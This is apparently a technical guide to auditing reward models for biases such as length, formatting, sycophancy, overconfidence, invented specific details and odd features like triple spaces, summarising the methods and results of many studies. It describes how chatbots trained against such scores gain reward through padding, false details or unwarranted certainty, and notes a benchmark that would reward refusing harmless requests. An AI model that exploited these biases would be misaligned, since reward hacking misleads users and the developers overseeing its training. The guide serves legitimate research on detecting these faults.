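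They then trained a chatbot against each reward model, sorted its answers and the starting model's into groups 20 tokens wide by length, and compared the scores within each group. On WebGPT the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, so nearly all the gain came from writing longer answers. The share of the gain that length couldn't explain was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the answers were already near the maximum length before training.

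In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting chatbot to the starting model about as often as they preferred the normally trained one. On WebGPT, the length-trained chatbot won 56% of the time and the normally trained one 58%. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. The judges may favour long answers themselves, as the researchers acknowledge, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained chatbot's.

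A raw correlation between length and score is much weaker evidence of length bias than these experiments. Suppose a reward model gives every correct answer 4 points and every wrong one 2, and ignores length. If 80% of the long answers in the test set are correct but only 40% of the short ones, the long answers will average 3.6 points and the short ones 2.8, and an auditor who relies on the correlation will report a length bias that doesn't exist.

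Pooling answers to different prompts makes this worse. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so a model could score every answer to an essay prompt five points above every answer to a yes-or-no question without changing any preference. Essays are longer, so the pooled correlation between length and score would rise sharply. An auditor should calculate the correlation within each prompt and then average. When Fein and colleagues did this for five reward models, with 64 answers to each prompt, the average size of the correlation was only 0.10.

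### Adding controls

Regression with controls tries to separate features that occur together. The auditor takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and fits an equation such as:

score gap = b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in correctness) + b₃ × (difference in formatting)

b₁ is the estimated effect of length when correctness and formatting stay the same. For the model that ignores length, b₁ would be zero, as it should be, only if someone has recorded which answers are correct. Any feature the auditor didn't measure can still bias the estimate. And if nearly every long answer also has headings, there are too few long answers without headings to separate the two effects.

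A cruder version, which needs no equation, compares a reward model's accuracy when the better answer is longer with its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) splits RewardBench this way. FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, picked the better answer 95% of the time when it was longer and 78% when it was shorter. For INF-ORM, a much larger model, the figures were 97% and 96%. A gap like FsfairX's is a good reason to look further, although the short correct answers may come from harder categories of question. The groups can also be very small. Where the better answer had less bold text, every model scored exactly 66.67% or 100%, which suggests that the group held only a handful of pairs.

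### Matched pairs and rewriting twice

An auditor who uses matched pairs doesn't need to list every other feature that might affect the score, but someone has to make the pairs. A program can remove bold text by stripping out the asterisks. Changing length or tone requires a rewrite, usually by a language model, and the rewrite tends to change other features too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem using whether a film review starts with a vowel, a feature that shouldn't matter. They added typos only to the reviews with an opening vowel. One of these scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone comparing the two versions would conclude that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

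Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it started with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so the difference between them, zero, is the effect of the vowel alone. For an answer that has the feature to begin with:

effect = r(second rewrite, feature restored) − r(first rewrite, feature removed)

The auditor compares the two rewrites, not the original answer, and averages the effect over many answers. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of averages drifted away from zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

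The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and that those side effects add to the score independently of the feature. Fixing typos probably satisfies both assumptions, but lengthening an answer may not, because the language model can introduce errors that it wouldn't introduce when shortening one. Those errors would stay in the comparison, so an auditor still has to read a sample of the pairs.

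The results also depend on which answers the test starts with. The paper shows that removing lists from answers that have them can give substantially different results from adding lists to answers that don't.

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench and found much smaller effects of length than a comparison of averages suggested. They argue that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. That is plausible for the models they tested, but hard to reconcile with the result for the older WebGPT reward model, where almost all of the gain in score disappeared once the answers had similar lengths.

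### How many pairs a test needs

In a hypothetical test, a reward model scores 400 matched pairs, each containing a concise answer and a padded one that adds no information. It scores the padded answer higher in 248 pairs, or 62%. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about 57% to 67%. The interval excludes 50%, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

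A weaker bias takes more pairs to detect. If the true rate were 55%, a test with 400 pairs would find a significant difference from 50% only about half the time. To find it 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the auditor needs:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780 pairs

A true rate of 60% is twice as far from 50% and needs only about a quarter as many, roughly 195.

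These numbers are valid only if the pairs are independent. Four padded versions of each of 100 answers carry less information than 400 separate pairs, so in that case the auditor should calculate the interval by resampling whole prompts. The auditor should also report the average score gap, because the rate doesn't measure the size of the effect. The padded answers could score 0.05 points higher or 2 points higher, which correspond to predicted preferences of 51% and 88%.

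### Bold text, lists and emojis

Formatting is easier to test in isolation than length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected chatbot answers that contained a formatting pattern, removed the pattern, and had seven preference models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each pattern. For five of these models, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model favoured the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half.

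| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |

With 200 pairs, results within about seven points of 50% are compatible with no bias. ArmoRM's figures for lists and emojis are within that range, but its figure for bold text is well outside it. FsfairX strongly favours bold text and strongly penalises emojis, so these results don't show a general "style bias". OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, has a stronger preference for lists than the original.

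Zhang and colleagues also looked for the source. In about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, bold text appeared in 7.6% of the answers that people preferred and 4.5% of the others. In GPT-4's judgments on the AlpacaEval benchmark, the figures were 43% and 17%. These are correlations again, and better chatbots may simply use more bold text.

In their next, more convincing experiment, they removed every example with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer always won. A reward model trained on the cleaned data favoured lists in 51% of test pairs. When list pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the rate rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold text, making up 0.7% of the data with bold pairs raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

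In the dataset where list pairs make up 0.14% of records, an auditor who read 500 random records would see fewer than one list pair on average, so checking the labels can't replace testing the model.

### Five reward models, five biases

Fein and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, on three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

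The length test used school maths problems, where a padded answer can stay correct. Each problem had three answers: a correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one (184) and a padded version of the correct one (477). The overconfidence test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and measured how much accuracy fell on four question sets. The sycophancy test added a suggested answer to the user's message, using only questions that the reward model got right without one.

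| Reward model | Correct answer beats wrong one, unpadded | Correct answer beats wrong one, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agrees with user's wrong answer | Agrees with user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% | 96% |
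| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% | 89% |

The older model favors longer answers. It can't tell correct from wrong answers of similar length, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when that answer is much longer. The four newer models favor shorter answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove length bias from their training data went too far. But each padded answer is a single rewrite by Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak model. Any repetition or mistakes it introduced would also lower the scores, so bad writing may explain some of the apparent penalty on length.

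The overconfidence results are worse. A reward model may reasonably score a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one, but it should score both above a wrong one. On one set of maths questions, Skywork's Llama model scored the hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it favoured the hedged one in 0.7% of cases. Training a chatbot on such scores would teach it to sound certain whether or not it knew the answer.

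Position bias varied a lot by dataset. The researchers listed four options in each question and moved the correct one around. On maths questions, the Skywork Llama model's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but there was no difference on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. DeBERTa was biased towards the last option and the other models towards the first. A test on a single dataset could easily have missed the bias.

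The Allen Institute model shows the clearest sycophancy. It almost always agrees when the user is right and agrees 58% of the time when the user is wrong, on questions that it otherwise answers correctly. Most of DeBERTa's 63% probably isn't sycophancy, because the model picks the correct answer only 60% of the time even when the user suggests it. A weak model gets some questions right by luck, and almost any change to the prompt can make it get them wrong. An auditor could separate this effect from sycophancy by adding a sentence of similar length that suggests no answer.

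The fifth bias is a preference for particular models' writing styles. Fein and colleagues calculated how likely each of ten language models was to produce 4,800 chatbot answers, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was weak, between 0.08 and 0.12 depending on the reward model, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. This is the least secure of the five findings because it uses the correlation method, and answers typical of one language model may also be clearer or more accurate.

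Their proposed fix works inside the reward model. They average the internal activations (the numbers that the network computes before producing a score) for padded answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that represents padding. For each new answer they remove the part of its activations h that lies along p:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p

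Setting α = 1 removes the whole component. This raised the Allen Institute model's accuracy on padded answers from 56% to 76% and cut the average loss from hedging to less than two points for every model. Average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers had allowed a drop of up to five points, which is generous because about five points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

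The strength of the correction also needs tuning. A separate test measured whether the scores favoured "high confidence" labels on correct answers. Applying the correction at full strength doubled the correlation for one Skywork model but cut it by more than half for another. The correction failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

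### When people want the longer answer

People sometimes want longer answers because the added detail is useful, and Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate thing to reward. Whether a reward model that prefers padded answers 62% of the time is biased therefore depends on how often readers prefer them. If readers also choose them 62% of the time, the model is predicting their preferences correctly, but even a 50% rate would be too high if readers dislike padding.

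The auditor therefore has to show people the same pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used RATE to build pairs for 100 questions per feature and collected three human judgments on each pair. They then tested four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges.

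A strong preference for a feature may not be a bias if people share it. The reward models favoured the answer structured with lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked structure about as much, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The three language-model judges picked the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people picked it in about 50%.

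Bharadwaj and colleagues report both the gap between the model's rate and people's and how often the two disagree on a pair. The invented test shows how these measures differ. Suppose most readers prefer the padded answer in 180 of the 400 pairs, or 45%, which is 17 points below the model's 62%. If only the model favours the padded answer in 130 pairs and only the readers do in 62, they disagree on 192 pairs, or 48%. The 95% interval for the gap is about 10 to 24 points.

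The gap is a better measure of bias towards padding than disagreement, which includes ordinary noise because two people would often disagree as well. In the study's sycophancy test, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 41% of pairs but chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did.

The way the paper counts ties probably inflates the gaps. People could answer "tie", and the formula counts that as a vote against the altered answer. Reward models almost never give two answers exactly equal scores, so their rates look higher by comparison.

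The researchers then examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used lists, annotators had chosen the answer with lists 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Across the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. This suggests that the models exaggerate patterns in their training data. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with added list pairs shows that a small skew can have this effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the models on pairs that penalised each feature. Average disagreement fell from 39% to 33%, though it rose slightly for structure and sycophancy.

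Human preference isn't always the right standard. If a developer has promised accuracy, flattery isn't acceptable in its reward model even if half of readers pick the flattering answer. Fein and colleagues' standard is better for these cases: a reward model should never score a wrong answer above a correct one because of length or tone alone. This standard doesn't depend on taste, but it works only where someone can check the answer.

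An auditor can also vary the request, for example by asking for a one-sentence answer. A legitimate preference for detail should then disappear. If the reward model still scores the long answer higher, its preference is hard to defend as what users want.

### What RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 measure

Two public benchmarks offer ready-made tests. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is designed to separate substance from style. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer in most of the benchmark, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors. For maths and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had one correct and one incorrect solution.

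In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" instead. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66.

Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The "easy" score covers the three comparisons where the correct answer has the richer style, the "normal" score covers the three where the styles match, and the "hard" score covers the three where the incorrect answer has the richer style. The best model in the 2024 results scored 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard. Guessing would give 50% on each.

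The three scores need to be read together. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that judges content should do well on all of them. When Shinoda and colleagues applied an existing length correction to FsfairX, its hard score rose from 50% to 80%, but its easy score fell from 88% to 60% and the overall average didn't change. The correction had turned a bias towards long, formatted answers into one against them. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses only the hard comparisons from RM-Bench, alongside two other tests, so that part of its evaluation would show such a change as a large improvement.

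RM-Bench reports a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' scores on its benchmark and the quality of models trained with them. The paper calls this link strong, but it is based on only four reward models and falls just short of statistical significance. The correlation for the original RewardBench is lower, at 0.21.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and "ties". In five of the six areas, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The ties area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The top model in the original results averaged 84.1% but scored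 only 66.3% on precise instructions.

A high benchmark score leaves many things untested, including whether a reward model is biased by style. *UNMASK* (2026) ran an automated search for shortcuts in RewardBench 2 and found that length and formatting helped identify the rejected answers in the on-topic category, and that Markdown headers were informative in the factual category. The search didn't involve a reward model, so it shows that these shortcuts exist but not whether any model uses them.

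The safety area has a more basic gap, since it doesn't test whether a reward model favors refusing harmless requests. Each prompt comes with one refusal, which is the correct choice, and three answers that comply, so a reward model that always scored refusals highest would get full marks. RM-Bench covers this better, with 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game.

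The benchmark also doesn't reliably predict how well a reward model will work in training. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with how well the models picked the best of 16 answers. But when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those scoring between about 50 and 68 produced similar results, and some top scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the chatbot being trained. The researchers call a good score necessary but not sufficient for good results in training.

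### Memorised models and users

Overlap between training and test data can inflate any of these results. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from an earlier training set because they overlapped with RewardBench. Malik and colleagues used mostly unpublished prompts to address this kind of problem. But new prompts may not be enough, because a reward model can also memorise who wrote the answers and who judged them.

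Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model memorises individual comparisons. They trained the same small model on 25 different selections of a dataset, so that each comparison was present in 20 and absent from five. The memorisation score is the probability the model gives the preferred answer when the comparison was in training, minus the probability when it wasn't, so 90% and 40% give a score of 0.5. They then regressed the results on 84 features of the answers, plus information about users and conversations, to see what predicted high scores.

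The answers in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, came from 21 language models. Apart from how strongly the user preferred one answer, which model wrote that answer best predicted whether the reward model had memorised the comparison. The reward model never saw the models' names, so it must have learned their writing styles. On comparisons it hadn't seen, it did much worse when people had preferred an answer from a usually unpopular model. It had also learned that longer answers tend to win, and had to memorise the comparisons that a shorter answer, sometimes a single word, had won.

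In the second dataset, Community, all the answers in a comparison came from the same model, and the reward models' accuracy varied with the users instead. The reward models did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's makers ran to include more of them. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between their English or topics and those of other users, and treat the result as an artefact of recruitment. But education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so a regression can't separate their effects. The researchers also say that their results show associations, not causation.

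A random held-out sample of the training dataset makes a poor test set for an audit. It contains the same chatbots and the same groups of users, so a reward model can do well by recognising them. A better test uses answers from chatbots that are absent from the training data and judgments from people recruited separately.

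## Searching for biases that are not yet on any list

Tests for length, formatting or sycophancy bias start from a bias that someone already suspects. Few people would think to check whether a reward model gives higher scores to text with triple spaces between words, but one of the best-ranked open models does on some topics. To find biases like this, an auditor needs a way to come up with possible biases as well as test for them. One way is to have a language model propose biases and refine them using the reward model's scores. Another is to score every possible one-word answer to a question and read the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

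### Letting a language model propose the biases

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, the Skywork reward model that was built on Llama 3.1 8B and led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They count a feature as a bias if, in matched pairs, the answer with the feature scores higher on average but Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judges, prefers that answer less than half the time.

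The search needs only the reward model's scores, not its internals. It runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or political opinions:

1. Language models write prompts on the topic, six open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt and proposes features that set the high-scoring ones apart. The researchers reverse the scores before showing them, so the model looks for faults in answers that really scored well. They also don't mention reward model biases, in case it just lists the famous ones.
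3. After merging similar proposals, the researchers keep 64 candidates. Another model rewrites answers to add each feature, the reward model scores both versions, and Claude picks the better one.
4. The 16 candidates that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from Claude survive. A language model writes four variations on each, and the testing repeats. Five rounds cover 320 candidates.
5. The researchers test the last ten on prompts held back from the search, using rewrites by models from three companies. They then remove duplicates and anything they don't consider undesirable.

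The search found the triple-space bias by chance. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors as a candidate. Spelling errors lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 points on average, and doubled words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised the score by 0.91 points, and the search then settled on triple spaces. If it had dropped every candidate with a negative first result, it would not have reached triple spaces this way.

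### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

Seventeen candidates, from seven of the 20 topics, went to a final test on unseen prompts, and ten passed. This table shows five of the 17, with the average gain in score for each rewriting model.

| Added feature | Topic | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | political opinions | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.00 | yes |
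| Uncited quotation from a named official | made-up events | 1.29 | 1.24 | 1.10 | yes |
| Claim to learn continuously | AI consciousness | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.57 | yes |
| Advice to see a professional if distressed | conspiracy theories | 2.80 | 3.20 | 2.46 | yes |
| Long bullets of several sentences | TikTok ideas | 6.37 | 0.27 | 0.99 | no |

To pass, a feature had to show a significant effect with at least two of the three rewriters. The last row shows why this rule matters, since GPT-5 mini's long bullets gained more than six points while the other models' versions gained little. The search had used only GPT-5 mini, to save money, so it probably selected for that model's writing habits as well as for the feature.

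Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The average effect ranged from a gain of 2.37 points for conspiracy theories to a loss of 3.68 for workplace emails. It was clearly positive on 11 topics and clearly negative on seven. The mean across all 20 was only 0.07 points, so an auditor who pooled the topics would have found almost no effect.

The finding about hallucinated content is more worrying. The prompts asked about plausible events that never happened, such as a newspaper's correction of a poll. In one case, the model originally answered that it couldn't provide information about specific articles, and the rewrite added a denial from an invented editor. The researchers suspected a broader bias toward specific false details that aren't obviously wrong, and wrote a description of it themselves. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which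 corresponds to a predicted 93% preference for the version with the details. Claude preferred that version only 16% of the time. The search had found only a special case of this bias, so it is worth reading the pairs and trying broader descriptions before reporting a result.

Some of the other findings are less secure. In several published examples, the original answer is a bare refusal, such as "I can't help with that", and the rewrite keeps the refusal but adds a sentence, for example advice to see a mental health professional. Adding almost any relevant sentence might raise the score of such a short answer, and a control with a different sentence of the same length would settle this. It is also debatable whether the advice makes the answer worse. The only evidence is Claude's verdict and the researchers' own reading, so an auditor should show the final pairs to people.

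### Fifty candidates give 2.5 false findings

A search that tests many candidate biases will probably flag some that aren't real, just by chance. Suppose an auditor tests 50 candidates at the usual 5% significance level and none of them is real. Each has a 5% chance of looking significant, so on average 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 of them will. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

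The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/50 = 0.001, and the chance of any false finding falls to 5% at most. The stricter threshold makes real biases harder to detect, so keeping the same 80% power takes about 2.2 times as many pairs. The auditor also has to count every candidate tested, including those dropped along the way.

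The other remedy is to test on fresh data. The auditor searches freely on one set of prompts, then tests the finalists on prompts that weren't used to choose them. The correction then has to cover only the finalists, so eight finalists would need a threshold of about 0.006. Wang and colleagues corrected their final test for 17 candidates rather than 320. Fresh prompts don't protect against a rewriting model that makes the same unwanted change every time, so the confirmation needs new rewriters too.

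*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses both remedies in a similar search, for hidden biases in language models that screen job, loan and university applications. It generates candidate biases from only 30 applications and tests each one on as many as 766 to 2,500, depending on the task. The tests run in stages and can stop early, which saves about a third of the cost. But checking the results repeatedly makes false positives more likely, so the early thresholds have to be much stricter. With 50 candidate biases, the paper's formula would require a p-value of about 0.000003 halfway through the data, relaxing to 0.001 at the end. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for biases in model judges, also checks its findings on a separate dataset.

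### Refining candidates or generating more

A flat best-of-N search proposes all the candidates at once, tests them and keeps the best, which is simpler than refining them over five rounds. Wang and colleagues compared three designs, each with 320 candidates per topic, on the strength and variety of the biases found. The five-round search did best, followed by a three-round search with more variations per round and then the flat search. This ranking is plausible but could easily change with more runs, because they ran each design only once and only six topics produced any biases that passed validation.

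Other evidence shows that feedback from the scores improves the proposals. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another, then tested each explanation in both directions. Adding the feature named in the explanation to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Smaller models trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%, so more than half of their explanations still failed.

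He and colleagues also applied their method to the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and identified six candidate biases from 50 pairs of answers. These include polished language, repetition of the user's details and precise statements of uncertainty. The last is a bias only when the precision is unjustified, since a well-founded margin of error improves an answer.

OpenAI has searched its own private reward models in a different way. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write rubrics that make a judge agree with the reward model as often as possible. For a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, a top-scoring rubric rewarded concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and favoured accepting the user's premise. For a reward model trained on the preferences of people who know OpenAI's policies well, the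 rubrics gave more weight to accuracy and penalised invented details.

These descriptions are useful leads, but the rubrics for ordinary users matched the reward model's choice in only about 76% of unseen comparisons. The method also matches overall verdicts without testing each criterion separately, so a criterion could appear in a rubric because it usually accompanies something else the reward model scores highly.

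### Scoring every one-word answer

Reward models read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, some of them whole words. In an exhaustive token search, an auditor submits every token as an answer to one prompt and ranks them by score, so no language model is needed to propose anything. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested ten open reward models, nine of them from RewardBench's top 20, all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. Gemma 2's vocabulary contains about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, including code fragments and emojis.

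Two small models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, with "wonder" and "hope" close behind, while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The lowest-ranked entries were mostly slurs and words for violence on the Gemma model, and mostly broken code on the Llama model. Both models also ranked ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom, with "homosexuals" second from last on the Llama model. Christian and colleagues suspect such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples.

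The researchers repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". The rankings for "best" and "worst" weren't opposites, because some non-answers, such as "depends", scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. But after they accounted for how positive or negative each word was, this held clearly in eight models for "worst" and in only two for "best", so it isn't a consistent bias.

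The human rankings used for comparison came from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher, and covered some 7,500 items in about 1.8 million comparisons. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a reward model and the website was 0.29, which means the two put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. "Black people" ranked around 203rd on the website but 6,591st on average among the reward models. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

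One-word answers reveal less about full ones than the rankings suggest. The Gemma model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.6, but gave the same word 9.0 when it was between pairs of asterisks, the usual marks for bold text. That difference is about six times the gap between "LOVE" and "miracle", which ranked some 20 places lower, so a few formatting marks can affect the score far more than the choice of word. The reward models also learned mostly from full answers, so their scores for single words may be unreliable. A low score for a group's name as the "greatest thing ever" doesn't show that the model penalises a helpful paragraph about that group. Matched pairs of full answers would test that directly.

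There are too many possible longer answers to score them all, so Christian and colleagues started with filler text and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise or lower the score, using the model's gradients to choose the swaps. This requires access to the model's weights, not just its scores. The highest-scoring results were often ungrammatical, such as a string that combined "authentic Love" with "Cheers friend!" These results show what the reward model scores highly, but a chatbot might never write anything like them.

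Reading the ends of a list of 256,000 tokens is also an informal search, and almost anyone who does it will notice some pattern. A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reduced the risk of finding spurious patterns by using existing word lists from psychology, 54 versions of the prompt and corrected significance tests.

### What a search that finds nothing establishes

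A search that finds no biases is informative only if it would probably have found one if one existed. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting biases toward three features that a program can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. For any answer with the feature, they raised the reward and lowered the score that stood in for the judge's. They also added random noise to both scores, then checked whether the language model proposed the planted feature.

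The language model often proposed the planted feature, even when its effect was tiny compared with the noise. This is limited reassurance, because a language model might suggest headers or lists whatever the scores are. The success rate depended heavily on how common the feature was in the sampled answers, and fell when almost none or almost all of them had it. Each success rate also came from only ten trials, so even ten successes would be compatible with a true rate of 72%. The check covered only the initial proposals, not the later rounds or the statistical tests.

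The spacing results show that the full search misses things. It reported no biases for medical advice, ethical dilemmas or odd but harmless requests, yet when the researchers tried triple spaces on those topics, the score rose by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Claude's preferences aren't reported for those topics, but on political questions Claude preferred the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time.

Small biases are also easy to miss, though they could still matter in training. With about 240 prompts per topic, the 95% interval for the spacing effect was typically about 0.3 points either way. At that precision, a test with the 0.001 threshold would reliably detect only biases of about 0.65 points or more, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 66%.

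An exhaustive token search covers every one-token answer to its prompt, but finding nothing odd among them is only weak evidence that other prompts or longer answers are free of bias.

An auditor who finds nothing should report the topics searched, the number of candidate biases, the smallest bias the tests could reliably detect, and how many planted biases the search recovered. If it recovered 18 out of 20, the estimated recall would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. The planted biases should include strange ones, such as triple spaces, because a search that recovers only familiar biases adds little to the standard tests.

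## Testing whose values and which dialects a reward model favours

An auditor can test whether a reward model scores an answer higher for expressing certain values, mentioning a certain identity or using a certain dialect. Much as in the earlier tests, the auditor changes one feature, keeps the rest the same and compares the scores. The results are harder to judge than a preference for triple spaces, which few people would defend, because people disagree about what a fair reward model would do. A measured gap between groups therefore doesn't by itself show a fault.

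### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model. In the search of one-word answers, the reward model built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first and the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. Christian and colleagues' follow-up study tested whether this difference was part of a pattern.

The researchers used a word list from psychology that covers two broad kinds of value. "Agency" words concern a person's own goals, such as success and ability, and "communion" words concern relationships, such as family and friendship. They submitted the words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared each category's median rank across ten open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma.

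The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, was 0.40 to 0.43, a medium-sized effect. Even the Llama-based models placed more communion words than agency words in their top ten, an average of 3.7 compared with 2.3. For the Gemma-based models, the figures were five and zero.

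The prompts about the worst thing are a useful control because a reward model might score some words highly whatever the question. For agency and communion, the difference between the two families reversed on these prompts, as it should if the scores reflect values. A second word list gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did as both the best and the worst thing, while Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher as both. Those differences may reflect the words themselves more than values.

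Christian and colleagues then looked for the same split in the base models. They compared the probability that each one gave to a word, using the formula:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives a word 10% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. The weighting keeps out words that neither model would write, where a tiny difference in probability can produce a huge ratio. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. The agency–communion split also appeared in a smaller test of versions without instruction training, so it begins in pretraining, when a model learns from vast amounts of general text.

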